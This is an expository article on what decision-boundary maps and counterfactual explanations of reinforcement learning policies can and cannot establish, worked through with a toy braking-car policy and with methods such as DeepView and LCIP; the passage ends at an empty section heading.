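# Decision-boundary maps and counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning policies: what they can and cannot establish

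## Policies, decision boundaries and counterfactuals, and the claims they are used to support

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. The program, called the agent, observes its situation, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and then acts again in a new situation. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward. The result is a policy, a function that takes a description of the situation and returns an action. The policy is now often a neural network, and a person can learn almost nothing from its weights about why, for example, it brakes in one situation and accelerates in another.

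Two kinds of explanation are commonly used to interpret a policy after training. A decision-boundary map shows where in the space of all possible situations the policy's action changes. A counterfactual explanation describes something that would have had to be different, usually the situation itself, for the policy to act differently. Both are useful, but it is easy to draw conclusions from them that they don't support.

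### States, actions and policies

The usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) records each step as a tuple $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$ of state, action, reward and next state. A sequence of steps is a trajectory. The agent's goal is a high return, which is the sum of its rewards, usually weighted by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 so that later rewards count for less.

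A deterministic policy returns one action in state $s$, $\pi(s) = a$, while a stochastic policy returns a probability for each action, $\pi(a \mid s)$. Many methods also estimate an action value $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and following some policy afterwards, and pick the action with the highest value.

An agent often sees only part of the true state. The Atari agents in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) take four video frames as input, which may not contain everything about the game. The state that matters for explaining a policy is whatever the policy takes as input, so "state" here includes such partial observations.

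A toy policy makes the rest easier to follow. A car is driving behind another vehicle. Its state has three variables: the gap $d$ in metres, the closing speed $v$ in metres per second (how fast the gap is shrinking) and the wetness of the road $w$, from 0 for dry to 1 for soaked. It has two actions, braking and not braking. The policy computes a score

$$g = 2v - d + 20w$$

and brakes when $g$ is above 0. At $d = 30$, $v = 10$, $w = 0$ the score is $20 - 30 + 0 = -10$, so the car does not brake. Nobody trained this policy, and that is its advantage: anyone can check an explanation of it against the formula, which is exactly what one can't do with a large network.

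### Regions and boundaries

With a finite list of actions, a deterministic policy cuts the state space into pieces. Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, gives the formal version. The action region of $a$ is the set of states in which the policy chooses $a$:

$$\mathcal{R}_a = \{ s \in S : \pi(s) = a \}.$$

The regions don't overlap, and together they cover every state. The decision boundary between actions $a$ and $b$ is

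$$\Gamma_{ab} = \overline{\mathcal{R}_a} \cap \overline{\mathcal{R}_b},$$

where the bar stands for the closure of a set, i.e. the set together with its edge. In words, a state lies on the boundary if there are states as close to it as you like where the policy does $a$, and others just as close where it does $b$. Pokou states all this for optimal policies, but the definitions make no use of optimality, so they fit a mediocre policy just as well. (The theorems about how simple the boundaries are don't transfer so freely. They rest on regularities that an arbitrary neural network may lack.)

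For the car, the boundary is the plane $d = 2v + 20w$. On a dry road it becomes the line $d = 2v$, and if the closing speed is also fixed at 10, the only switching point is a gap of 20 metres. At exactly 20 metres the score is tied at 0, and the car does not brake because braking requires a score above 0. Such ties need a convention. *Low-Complexity Policy Tessellations in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) fixes a tie-breaking rule in advance, so that every state belongs to exactly one region.

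That shorter paper also defines a margin as the value of the best action minus the value of the second-best. A small margin means the two actions are nearly tied. Pokou computes it from the optimal action values, which are rarely available for a trained policy, so in practice the margin has to come from the policy's own scores. If we read $g$ as the score for braking minus the score for not braking, the car's margin at the example state is 10. The scale of this number is arbitrary, because multiplying $g$ by a hundred would make every margin a hundred times larger without changing the car's behavior in any state. Margins can still rank the states of one policy from clear-cut to doubtful, but comparing them between policies takes more care.

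All of this assumes that the policy returns one action from a list. Suppose instead that the car brakes with probability $1/(1 + e^{-g/10})$. This is about 27 per cent at the example state and rises smoothly as the gap closes. Braking doesn't switch on at any particular state, so the position of the boundary depends on the probability threshold chosen. On a dry road at 10 m/s, a threshold of 50 per cent puts the boundary at 20 metres, as before, and a threshold of 80 per cent puts it at about 6 metres. A threshold of 90 per cent gives no boundary at that speed, because the probability stays below 90 per cent even when the gap is zero. Many people plot the most probable action, which is one such choice of threshold. This is reasonable if the agent always takes its most probable action when it runs. If the agent instead chooses at random according to these probabilities, the map shows the 30-metre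 state as "not braking" even though the car will brake there more than a quarter of the time.

Continuous actions raise the same problem. If the policy returns a braking force equal to $g/20$ of the maximum, cut off at 0 and 1, then on a dry road at 10 m/s the car brakes at any gap under 20 metres, and with at least half force at 10 metres or less. A map could show either distance as "the boundary", provided it is labelled with the braking threshold used. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, describe counterfactuals for continuous actions as underexplored. Their method searches for a sequence of actions rather than a boundary. It looks for one that would have led to a better outcome while differing as little as possible from the sequence the agent took.

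### Counterfactual states

Counterfactual explanations came to reinforcement learning from work on classifiers, models that sort one input at a time into categories. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed them for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells the applicant that it would have approved the loan had the income been £45,000. This gives the applicant something to act on or contest without understanding the model. The approach draws on the philosopher David Lewis's analysis of "what if" statements, which considers the closest possible world in which the "if" part holds. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change to the input that gives the other result, with all other variables held constant.

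Olson and colleagues carried the idea over to policies and named the result a counterfactual state. In one of their examples an agent playing Space Invaders moves right, and the counterfactual state is a slightly altered screen on which it would shoot. Formally, for a policy $\pi$ and an actual state $s$, a counterfactual state is a solution of

$$\min_{s'} \ \text{distance}(s, s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi(s') \neq \pi(s).$$

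One can also require a particular alternative action $a'$ by changing the constraint to $\pi(s') = a'$. An answer that satisfies the constraint is valid because the policy does choose differently in $s'$. The explainer chooses the distance, which determines which of many possible answers counts as nearest.

For the car at 30 metres, changing only the gap to 19 metres gives a score of 1 and makes the car brake, so 19 metres is a valid counterfactual. There is no closest counterfactual, because the car does not brake at exactly 20 metres, and for any gap below 20 there is another slightly nearer to it, such as 19.9 and then 19.99. The minimum in the formula therefore doesn't exist here, and any actual method has to stop somewhere just past the boundary. This is harmless, but when a counterfactual is reported to three decimal places, the last digits may reflect where the method stopped.

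Wachter and colleagues say that a counterfactual describes how a decision depends on external facts, and does not convey the model's internal logic. It can show that a decision depends on a variable, but it can't rule out dependence on the variables it leaves unchanged, since a search for the nearest change need not alter every variable that matters. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, and asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. In the final version of the method, the answers for black students changed their race as well as their exam score, which shows that the network's predictions for those students depended on race. The answers for white students left race unchanged, but race may still have affected their predictions. Similarly, in the car example, "It would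 have braked at 19 metres" doesn't mention the road, yet at the original 30 metres a wetness of 0.6 brings the score to 2 and the car brakes.

A policy also differs from a loan model because the car's action now helps determine its next state, whereas a bank's decision on one applicant doesn't change the next applicant's file. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that definitions taken straight from classifiers miss this. Two states can have nearly identical features and yet be many steps apart, or have no path between them. The car can get from 30 metres to 19 by doing nothing for 1.1 seconds, but nothing it does will make the road wet. The agent also generates its own data as it goes, so unlike a classifier, it has no fixed training set against which to judge whether a changed state is realistic.

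Gajcin and Dusparic also point out that the causes of an action may lie in the past or the future. In their example, an agent in a grid of squares moves right because it picked up a blue key some steps earlier and is heading for the blue lock. A policy that reads only the current state, though, can respond to the earlier pick-up only if that state records it, say by showing that the agent holds a blue key. A counterfactual state can then capture that cause by removing the key, but it leaves out how the agent got the key and the aim it serves. Gajcin and Dusparic would therefore widen the definition to include changes to a goal, a preference between objectives or an outside event, and to allow the result to be a plan or an entire policy. These questions are worthwhile but different, and keeping "counterfactual state" for the narrow sense above helps to separate them.

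### Faithful and persuasive explanations

Suppose someone explains the car's policy by saying that it keeps a two-second gap. On a dry road this is correct, because at 10 m/s the car brakes when the gap is under 20 metres, which it would cover in two seconds. On a soaked road at the same speed, it brakes when the gap is under 40 metres, or four seconds, so the two-second rule is wrong there. The explanation sounds right because it matches what people think a careful driver should do, but that is not evidence that it is true of this policy.

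In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between faithful and persuasive explanations of language-processing models, and the same distinction applies to reinforcement learning policies. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reaches its output, and persuasive if people find it convincing. They call the second property "plausibility", but much of the literature on counterfactuals uses that word for whether a changed input could occur in the world, so "persuasiveness" and "realism" are safer terms. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be an explanation that is persuasive but not faithful. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge mistakes for the model's actual reasoning.

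Jacovi and Goldberg argue against testing an explanation's faithfulness by asking people whether it seems good or by measuring whether it helps them with a task. People can't judge whether an explanation matches the model's workings, because if they knew the workings they wouldn't need the explanation. To show why the second test fails, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their results would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

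They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, not all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation and will fail somewhere, so it is more useful to ask how faithful it is and for which inputs. The two-second rule, for example, is exact when $w = 0$ and becomes less accurate as the road gets wetter.

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the model's reasoning, but a boundary map can accurately show which action goes with which state without describing any reasoning. Their definition therefore needs to be adjusted so that an explanation's faithfulness depends on the claim someone uses it to support.

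### Four kinds of claim

Published taxonomies mostly classify methods. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers, finds no agreed classification, and proposes one based first on what a method explains: the whole policy, a sequence of interactions, or a single action. Classifying the conclusions people draw is more useful for judging an explanation, since one method can be used to support several conclusions. The four categories below, which are not standard, are meant only to help keep track of how much evidence a claim about a policy needs.

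A point claim is about one given state. "At 30 metres, closing at 10 m/s on a dry road, the car does not brake" is a point claim, and so is "at 19 metres it would". If the policy is deterministic, one run is enough to check each claim. A valid counterfactual state amounts to two point claims and the distance between the two states.

A region claim covers every state in a stated set, such as "On a dry road at 10 m/s, the car brakes at every gap under 20 metres and at none from 20 up." Algebra proves this claim for the toy formula. For a neural network, seeing the car brake at 19, 15 and 10 metres would establish three point claims, but the car might still not brake at around 12 metres. Drawing a map from sampled states always means inferring regions from points, even when the map shows solid blocks of colour.

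A reason claim is about why the policy acts as it does, whether the answer is a feature, an internal computation or a goal. Imagine a second car that divides the gap, less 20 metres times the wetness, by the closing speed, and brakes when the result is under two seconds:

$$\frac{d - 20w}{v} < 2.$$

As long as the vehicles are getting closer, this car brakes in exactly the same states as the first, so any map or counterfactual confined to those conditions is the same for both cars. The second rule is the first inequality rearranged, but the rearrangement is valid only for positive $v$. If the vehicle in front pulls away at 5 m/s from a gap of 30 metres, then $v = -5$. The first car's score is $-40$, and it does not brake. The second car computes $-6$, which is less than 2, and brakes. The two cars always computed differently, but this affected their braking only outside the mapped region.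 Pokou makes the related point that the regions depend only on the signs of the differences between action values, so many different value functions produce the same map. Jacovi and Goldberg list "same predictions if and only if same reasoning" as an assumption beneath much of the work on testing faithfulness, and the two cars are a reason not to rely on it heavily.

Finally, a conduct claim says what will happen when the policy acts step after step: "Starting from 30 metres, the car will stop without hitting the vehicle in front." The probability of a whole trajectory is

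$$p(\tau) = p(s_0) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

if we leave the rewards aside. A boundary map describes only the factor $\pi$. The other factors belong to the environment, and they can decide the matter. Suppose that the closing speed stays at 10 m/s until the car brakes. If the policy acts once a second, it sees gaps of 30, 20 and 10 metres, and first brakes at 10. Avoiding contact then takes a steady deceleration of more than $10^2 / (2 \times 10) = 5$ m/s². If it acts ten times a second it first brakes at 19 metres, and a little over 2.6 m/s² is enough. The policy and the map are the same in both cases. With weak brakes, one car hits the vehicle ahead and the other doesn't.

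The same dependence appears when one asks how much a policy's mistakes cost. Pokou shows that the shortfall of a policy $\pi$ against the optimal one is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi}}\big[\, V^*(s) - Q^*(s, \pi(s)) \,\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $V^*(s)$ is the best return obtainable from $s$, and $d^{\pi}$ is the distribution of states that $\pi$ itself visits, with earlier visits weighted more heavily. A policy can be wrong over half the map at no cost, if it never goes there. It can also be wrong in a thin sliver beside the boundary and pay for it on every trip.

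## Drawing the map: slices of the state space and projections of many variables

A policy with only two input variables is easy to map. The map is a grid over the two variables, with each point coloured by the action the policy returns there. Most policies have more than two inputs, and holding all but two fixed gives a slice. Images have far too many variables for that, so the usual approach is to compress each state into two new coordinates, which is called projection.

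### Slices

The car from the previous section brakes when $g = 2v - d + 20w$ is above 0, where $d$ is the gap, $v$ the closing speed and $w$ the wetness of the road. Its slice for a dry road fixes $w = 0$ and covers gaps from 0 to 100 metres and closing speeds from 0 to 20 m/s. With 200 evenly spaced values of each, the slice takes 40,000 queries, each running the policy on one state. Braking states are coloured red and the others blue, with paler colours where the margin is small. The picture is a red wedge on the short-gap side of the line $d = 2v$, with a pale band along the line. At 10 m/s, for example, the margin is 10 at a gap of 30 metres but only 1 at 21 metres.

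The grid points are about half a metre apart, even though the wedge looks solid. Suppose a neural network imitated this car but failed to brake at gaps between 12.1 and 12.4 metres. The grid has points at 12.06 and 12.56 metres and none in between, so the picture would be identical. A fine enough grid would show this fault but could still miss a narrower one.

The best-known real case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers computed the advice by dynamic programming, which works backwards through a model of the encounter to find the value of every advisory in every state. The resulting table exceeded two gigabytes, too much for the hardware on many aircraft, so Kyle Julian and colleagues trained neural networks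 to reproduce its values in a few megabytes. These networks learned by imitating the table and not by trial and error, although people often cite ACAS Xu alongside reinforcement learning policies. They are unusually convenient to map because one can draw the same slice from the table and compare the two pictures. A policy trained by trial and error normally has no such reference.

An ACAS Xu slice puts the aircraft at the centre and colours each point around it by the advisory given when the intruder is there. Each point represents two variables, the intruder's distance and direction. The mapmaker fixes the intruder's heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. A pilot could read the map without knowing anything about neural networks, but it holds only for those fixed values. The version that most researchers study has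 45 separate networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation, so changing either means mapping a different network.

Putting every variable on the grid is impractical because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 200 values per variable, two variables take $200^2 = 40{,}000$ queries and six take $200^6 = 6.4 \times 10^{13}$, or about two years of computing at a million queries per second. A coarser grid takes fewer queries but can still produce more pictures than anyone will look at. Suppose we draw 200 by 200 slices of ACAS Xu and give the three variables that each network's slice holds fixed only ten values apiece. That makes 1,000 slices per network and 45,000 in all, which would take 1.8 billion queries, or half an hour at the same speed.

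A program can look at them, though, if it knows what to measure. Pokou, in the shorter of the two 2026 papers, defines several measures for maps on a grid. One is the share of neighbouring pairs of grid points at which the action changes:

$$L_h = \frac{\text{neighbouring pairs with different actions}}{\text{all neighbouring pairs}}.$$

Another measure is the number of separate pieces that the action regions form. In the car's dry-road slice, the action changes between 279 of the 79,600 pairs of neighbouring grid points, or 0.35 per cent, and there are two pieces, one for each action. If most slices of a network had similar values but a few had five times as much boundary and a dozen pieces, those few would be the ones to inspect. Pokou uses the measures to describe optimal policies, but they work for any policy because they need only the actions on a grid. They are limited by the grid's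 resolution, so a fault that falls between grid points does not affect them.

### What a slice leaves out

Suppose a second car ignores the road and brakes when $2v - d$ is above 0. At $w = 0$ its score equals the original car's score in every state, so the two slices match exactly in both colour and shading. At $w = 1$ the cars act differently in some states. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the original car's score is $20 - 30 + 20 = 10$ and it brakes, while the second car's score is still $-10$ and it does not.

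The dry-road slice can't reveal this, even at twice the resolution. The margins wouldn't help either, because a margin measures how close the actions are at a state, not how quickly a change in another variable would bring them together. The slice supports region claims only about dry roads. Without the words "on a dry road", the claim becomes the two-second rule from the previous section, which fails on wet roads.

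The fix that takes the fewest queries is to redraw the slice at other values of the fixed variable. If we draw the car's slice at $w = 0$ and $w = 1$ and hatch every pixel where the two disagree, the hatching covers the band between $d = 2v$ and $d = 2v + 20$, a fifth of the picture. The reader can then see which parts of the map depend on the road. This takes 80,000 queries.

With several fixed variables, one can instead draw random settings for all of them, say 100 per pixel, which takes 4 million queries. An unhatched pixel then means that the action never changed in 100 tries. If the action differs in 3 per cent of the settings, all 100 tries miss it about 5 per cent of the time, and if it differs in 1 per cent, they miss it 37 per cent of the time. Random sampling will therefore find a variable that often matters, like the wetness here, but may well miss a rare combination that matters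 a great deal.

Where the fixed values come from also matters. Suppose the policy read the car's own speed as well, and the mapmaker fixed it at 10 m/s. A closing speed of 20 m/s would then mean that the vehicle ahead was reversing towards the car at 10 m/s. Half of the slice, everything with a closing speed above 10 m/s, would show how the policy responds to traffic driving backwards. The colours there are correct as point claims but not much use to someone who wants to know how the car drives, and a boundary there may be an accident of training that no drive will ever reach. Taking the fixed values from recorded drives reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the slice still combines them with gaps and closing speeds from elsewhere.

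### Projecting many variables onto a plane

A greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 variables. For a policy that plays a video game from such images, a slice would show what the policy does as two pixels get lighter or darker while the other 7,054 stay the same, which is not useful. The alternative is to take a collection of real states and use a program to lay them out on a plane.

A projection $P$ takes each state in the collection to a point on the plane and tries to keep similar states close together. UMAP and t-SNE are two widely used examples. This gives a scatter plot, which shows the states in the collection but nothing in between. To colour the gaps, one needs a mapping the other way, an inverse projection $P^{-1}$, that makes up a full state for any point on the plane. The map then colours each pixel $p$ by

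$$f\big(P^{-1}(p)\big),$$

where $f$ is the model being explained. Most of this work concerns classifiers, and researchers in the field call the result a decision map. For a policy one would put $\pi$ in place of $f$.

Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, built such a map in four steps. They project a dataset to the plane, lay a regular grid over the plane and turn every grid point back into a full input, run the network on these inputs, and colour the background by the predicted class and the network's certainty. The distinctive part is how they measure similarity. An ordinary projection of photographs might group them by brightness, which may have little to do with how the network sorts them. Schulz and colleagues therefore build the network's own outputs into the distance between two inputs $x$ and $y$. They place points $p_0, p_1, \ldots, p_n$ at equal steps along the straight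 line from $x$ to $y$ and add up

$$d(x,y) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-\lambda)\, d_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(f(p_{i-1}), f(p_i)\big) + \lambda\, d_S(p_{i-1}, p_i).$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ measures how much the network's class probabilities change over one step, $d_S$ is the ordinary distance between the inputs, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them.

Adding up along a line has an advantage over comparing the two ends. Imagine a car that brakes at gaps under 10 metres, doesn't brake from 10 to 15, and brakes again from 15 to 20. The states at 8 and 17 metres get the same action, so a comparison of the ends finds no difference. The line between them crosses two boundaries, and each crossing adds to the distance, so the projection has a reason to keep the two braking regions apart. (The exact definition uses the shortest path between the points by this measure. The straight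 line is an approximation and can make two states look further apart than they are, if a longer way round would avoid the boundaries.)

This formula isn't specific to classifiers. It doesn't need gradients, and it could take a policy's action probabilities in place of class probabilities. Because the distance grows at each boundary, the layout tends to separate classes even when they were close together to begin with. Neat, well-separated regions on a DeepView map are therefore partly a product of the method, and they aren't evidence that the network's boundaries are neat.

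To map a point on the plane back to an input, DeepView takes a weighted average of learned reference inputs, giving the most weight to those with nearby positions on the plane. The result may be a state that cannot occur. For example, if a ball is on the left in one game screen and on the right in another, their average has two faint balls. The policy will still return an action for this impossible screen, and the map will colour the pixel accordingly.

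Schulz and colleagues propose checking the inverse by projecting a data point to the plane, turning it back into a full input, and seeing whether the network gives the reconstruction the same class as the original. For a policy, one would compute the share of recorded states for which the policy chooses the same action after reconstruction. The check is more demanding on states that were not used to fit the inverse. It takes little compute, and anyone who publishes a projected map should report it. However, it tests the map only where there are recorded states, while the inverse is needed to fill in the spaces between them.

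### The surface behind a projected map

*Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (Wang and Telea, 2024) examines how much of the state space such a map covers. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the finding that every existing inverse projection turns the plane into a fixed, surface-like structure inside the data space. The map therefore shows where the model's boundaries cut through this one surface and gives no information about the model anywhere else.

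The inverse needs to be smooth so that neighbouring pixels stand for similar states, and a smooth mapping can bend and stretch a plane but can't make it fill a space of 784 dimensions. Wang and colleagues measure this effect for their own inverse before any adjustment by the user. They take 100 by 100 points on the plane and turn each into a full input. Around each resulting point, they collect the others within a tenth of the largest distance in the whole set and count the directions that each account for at least 5 per cent of the variation in this neighbourhood. The count should be two for a surface and three or more for a solid region. It is about two almost everywhere, with small areas of higher values near the data points. This held for images of handwritten digits and of clothing with 784 variables each, phone sensor readings with 561, and a 512-variable encoding of animal photographs.

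So a projected map is also a kind of curved slice. Like a flat slice, it doesn't show what the policy does in states off its surface. The mapmaker can describe a flat slice in a caption, such as "dry road", but can't do this for the surface behind a projection, because its position depends on the data and on two fitted mappings.

The car shows how this can mislead. Suppose drivers hang back in the rain, so that in every recorded state the wetness happens to be $w = d/100$. A projection needs only two coordinates to describe such data, say the gap and the closing speed, and the inverse will fill in $w = d/100$ at each pixel. On this surface the original car's score is

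$$2v - d + 20 \cdot \frac{d}{100} = 2v - 0.8d,$$

and the map shows a boundary at $d = 2.5v$. A reader would conclude that the car keeps a gap of two and a half seconds. A different car that ignores the road and brakes when $2v - 0.8d$ is above 0 gives the same map. But on a dry road, at 22 metres and 10 m/s, the original car has a score of $-2$ and doesn't brake, while this other car has a score of 2.4 and does. The two-and-a-half-second rule fits the original car only along the surface, and nothing in the picture says so.

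Unlike flat slices, maps that rely on an inverse projection can also give different pictures of the same model, depending on which inverse the mapmaker chooses. Wang and colleagues compare four inverse projections on the handwritten digits. Near one spot, a single stray 2 lies between the 4s and the 6s. Two of the methods, iLAMP and one based on radial basis functions, return an image of a 2 for that spot. The other two, NNinv and Wang and colleagues' own method, return a 6. NNinv, presented in *UnProjection*, trains a neural network to invert any projection. A competent digit classifier would presumably label the spot differently depending on the inverse. On the clothing images, the radial basis method returned a mixture of shoes and trousers at one spot.

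Equal distances on a projected map can also correspond to small changes of state in one place and large ones in another, so the nearest pixel of another colour may not represent the nearest counterfactual state. On the car's flat slice it does, as long as the wetness stays fixed and one agrees on how many metres of gap count the same as one metre per second. A projection may even put two very different states on the same spot. In the animal photographs, some photographs of cats land on top of those of wild animals, although the original data separates them. If a policy acts differently in two such states, their shared pixel can still have only one colour.

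Ideally, we would check that the state generated for a pixel projects back to that pixel. Wang and colleagues point out that this is impossible with t-SNE and other methods that give positions only to the data they started from. Between those data points, we can judge the generated states by little more than smoothness and whether they look sensible.

### Moving the surface

LCIP, short for loss-controlled inverse projection, is Wang and colleagues' reply to the fixed surface. It starts from the fact that a projection throws information away. An encoder network computes a code $z$ of 16 numbers for each data point, and a decoder network rebuilds the data point from its position $y$ on the plane together with $z$. Left alone, the encoder might simply repeat the position in $z$. So a third network tries to predict $y$ from $z$, and training rewards the encoder for making it fail:

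$$J = L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda L_{\text{adv}}.$$

Training the encoder and decoder to make $J$ small keeps the error $L_{\text{rec}}$ in rebuilding the data small and the error $L_{\text{adv}}$ in predicting the position large. Here $\lambda$ is the weight between the two errors and is unrelated to DeepView's $\lambda$. For the digits projected with UMAP, a separately trained model could explain 90 per cent of the variation in position from $z$ without the third network, and only 3 per cent with it.

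For the empty parts of the plane there is no data point to encode, so LCIP fills in $z$ by interpolating between its values at the data points. At this stage it still produces a single surface. But the user can now pick a place on the map and a data point to aim at, and move a slider $\alpha$ that shifts $z$ at that place towards the target's value:

$$q = \text{Dec}\big(p,\; z_p + \alpha\, K_\sigma(p, p_s)\,(z_t - z_{p_s})\big).$$

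Here $p_s$ is the chosen place, $z_t$ is the target's code, and $K_\sigma$ is a bell-shaped weight that fades with distance from $p_s$, so the surface bulges near the chosen place and stays fixed elsewhere. As the slider moves, the surface passes through states that the original map left out, and the map's colours change.

Wang and colleagues repeated the count of directions while shifting the whole surface towards one target, pooling the half a million points from 50 slider positions. The count rose from about two to about three. They expect it to grow with the number of targets, but do not report a count for several targets together. Three directions are still very few for data with 784 variables, and the user picked the new one. LCIP lets the user explore around a state of interest more than a fixed map does, but it falls far short of covering the state space.

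The method also depends on the data, because it can reveal how a variable the projection dropped affects the map only where that variable varies independently in the recordings. In the rainy-day example, all the recorded states satisfy $w = d/100$, so the projection loses nothing, leaving nothing for $z$ to record, and no target would pull the surface towards a short gap on a dry road. If the recordings included some dry roads with short gaps, a user could use those as targets and watch the boundary move.

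Wang and colleagues asked 15 people to tell ten real animal photographs from ten that LCIP had generated without user control. The participants were right 39.67 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, partly because they took small imperfections in the real photographs as signs of a fake. This suggests that LCIP's generated inputs can look very natural. That is less reassuring for policies, because a game screen can look sharp and still show a combination of score, lives and enemies that the rules never produce.

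All of these tests concern classifiers. DeepView's experiments use networks that classify images from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and the "decision maps" of *UnProjection* and of Wang and Telea are also maps of classifiers. LCIP's one demonstration on a decision map uses made-up data with three variables and six classes, chosen so that the surface itself could be shown in a figure, and its user study tested the images, not the maps. The mathematics carries over easily to policies, since a policy with a list of actions has the same form as a classifier. But a policy lacks a fixed dataset, as Gajcin and Dusparic noted. If the states for the map come from the policy's own runs, the map will be detailed where the policy usually goes and mostly invented where it rarely goes. Retraining the policy changes the states, the layout and the surface along with the boundary.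 Comparing two policies would require projecting a common pool of states with a distance that doesn't depend on either policy, which rules out DeepView's.

### When the boundary is simple

Every problem so far would be smaller if we knew in advance that the boundary was simple. If the car switches from braking to not braking exactly once as the gap grows at each closing speed, we don't need to test all 200 gaps. We can test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the switch, and repeat. This locates the switch to within one grid step in about 8 queries per closing speed, so the whole slice takes about 1,600 queries instead of 40,000.

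This shortcut works only if the decision switches once. The car in the earlier example brakes under 10 metres, doesn't brake from 10 to 15, and brakes again from 15 to 20. Starting with a range of 0 to 100 metres, the search tests 50, 25 and 12.5 metres, finds no braking at any of them, and closes in on 10 metres. The result suggests that the car brakes only under 10 metres, and misses the braking from 15 to 20 that the full grid would have shown.

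Some decision problems do guarantee a single switch for their optimal policy. Pokou brings together the conditions in the longer of the 2026 papers, drawing on classical results in operations research. They are easiest to see in a problem such as choosing how much stock to order. First, there is an ordering of the states from lower to higher, and of the actions too. For each action, a higher state brings at least as much reward and makes higher next states more likely. The condition that does most of the work is called increasing differences. If $s_2$ is a higher state than $s_1$ and $a_2$ a higher action than $a_1$, then

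$$Q^*(s_2,a_2) - Q^*(s_2,a_1) \;\geq\; Q^*(s_1,a_2) - Q^*(s_1,a_1),$$

where $Q^*$ is the optimal action value. In words, the case for the higher action never gets weaker as the state gets higher. It follows that some optimal policy never moves to a lower action when the state rises. If one variable is a plain number and we hold the rest fixed, the optimal action then changes only at thresholds, and each boundary is the graph of a threshold as a function of the other variables.

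Pokou's theorem about thresholds also lists a condition called submodularity. As printed, this is the increasing-differences inequality with the sign reversed. Both conditions can hold only if the two sides are equal, and then the preference between two actions is the same in a lower state as in a higher one, so there is no threshold. The submodularity condition looks like a slip. The argument for thresholds needs only increasing differences, so the result still holds without it.

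A further result is that each action region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so it can't have separate islands. This requires the much stronger assumption that, for every pair of actions, the set of states where one is at least as good as the other is convex. That has to hold for both actions in the pair, and two convex sets can divide a space only along a flat surface, so the assumption is effectively that the boundaries are flat (leaving aside large areas where the actions tie). The toy car's boundary happens to be flat, but few people would assume this of a neural network's boundaries.

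Under all these assumptions, the number of regions and boundaries grows with the number of actions and not with the number of state variables. Pokou also shows that a boundary search can exploit such structure. The experiments used artificial policies with two state variables and smooth, ordered boundaries. With 1,000 queries, a search that homes in on the boundaries misclassified 0.5 per cent of test states, against 11.9 per cent for a method that spread its queries at random. (The random method hardly improved between 25,000 and 100,000 queries, so the way it joined up the points probably held it back as well.) On policies without that structure, the boundary search misclassified 18.6 per cent of states with about 22,000 queries, compared with 0.004 per cent on the structured policies with a similar number. The search is therefore accurate only when the boundaries are simple, and someone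 with a trained network doesn't know beforehand whether they are.

The theorems start from properties of $Q^*$ that a network's own action values may not share, so a well-trained network may have a complicated boundary even if the optimal policy has a simple one. Pokou proves a result that connects the two. If a second set of action values differs from $Q^*$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, then the actions agree wherever the optimal margin is above $2\varepsilon$. Suppose that the car's rule were optimal, with $|g|$ as the margin, and that a network's values were off by at most 3. On a dry road at 10 m/s, the network would have to agree with the rule below 14 metres and above 26, but between those distances it could switch actions any number of times. For a real network, nobody knows $\varepsilon$, because it is the largest error over all states, including ones that never came up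 in training.

Pokou's shorter paper gives some direct evidence that learned policies can depart from a simple optimum. It solves eleven small problems exactly, seven about ordering stock and four about admitting customers to a queue, on grids of 825 and 651 states. Each optimal policy divides its grid into a few connected regions with fairly simple boundaries. The paper then applies three standard methods that learn action values from rewards to the same problems. On average, the learned policies disagreed with the optimal policy in 21 to 62 per cent of states on the stock problems and 12 to 13 per cent on the queue problems, so a map of the optimal policy would have been a poor guide to any of them.

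These learners used tables or collections of decision trees, not deep networks, and trained for about a second or less, so their errors are weak evidence of how far a modern policy would depart from the optimal one. Small neural networks did much better in the same experiments, with errors of about 1 per cent on the stock problems and under half a per cent on the queues. But they learned from the optimal actions themselves rather than from rewards, much as ACAS Xu's networks learned from their table. They also had 6,400 labelled examples, several times the number of states. Anyone who already has the optimal action for every state can compare the network with it directly. Otherwise, they have to map the trained network and can't assume that it is as simple as the optimal policy.

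## Fitting a readable rule to the boundary

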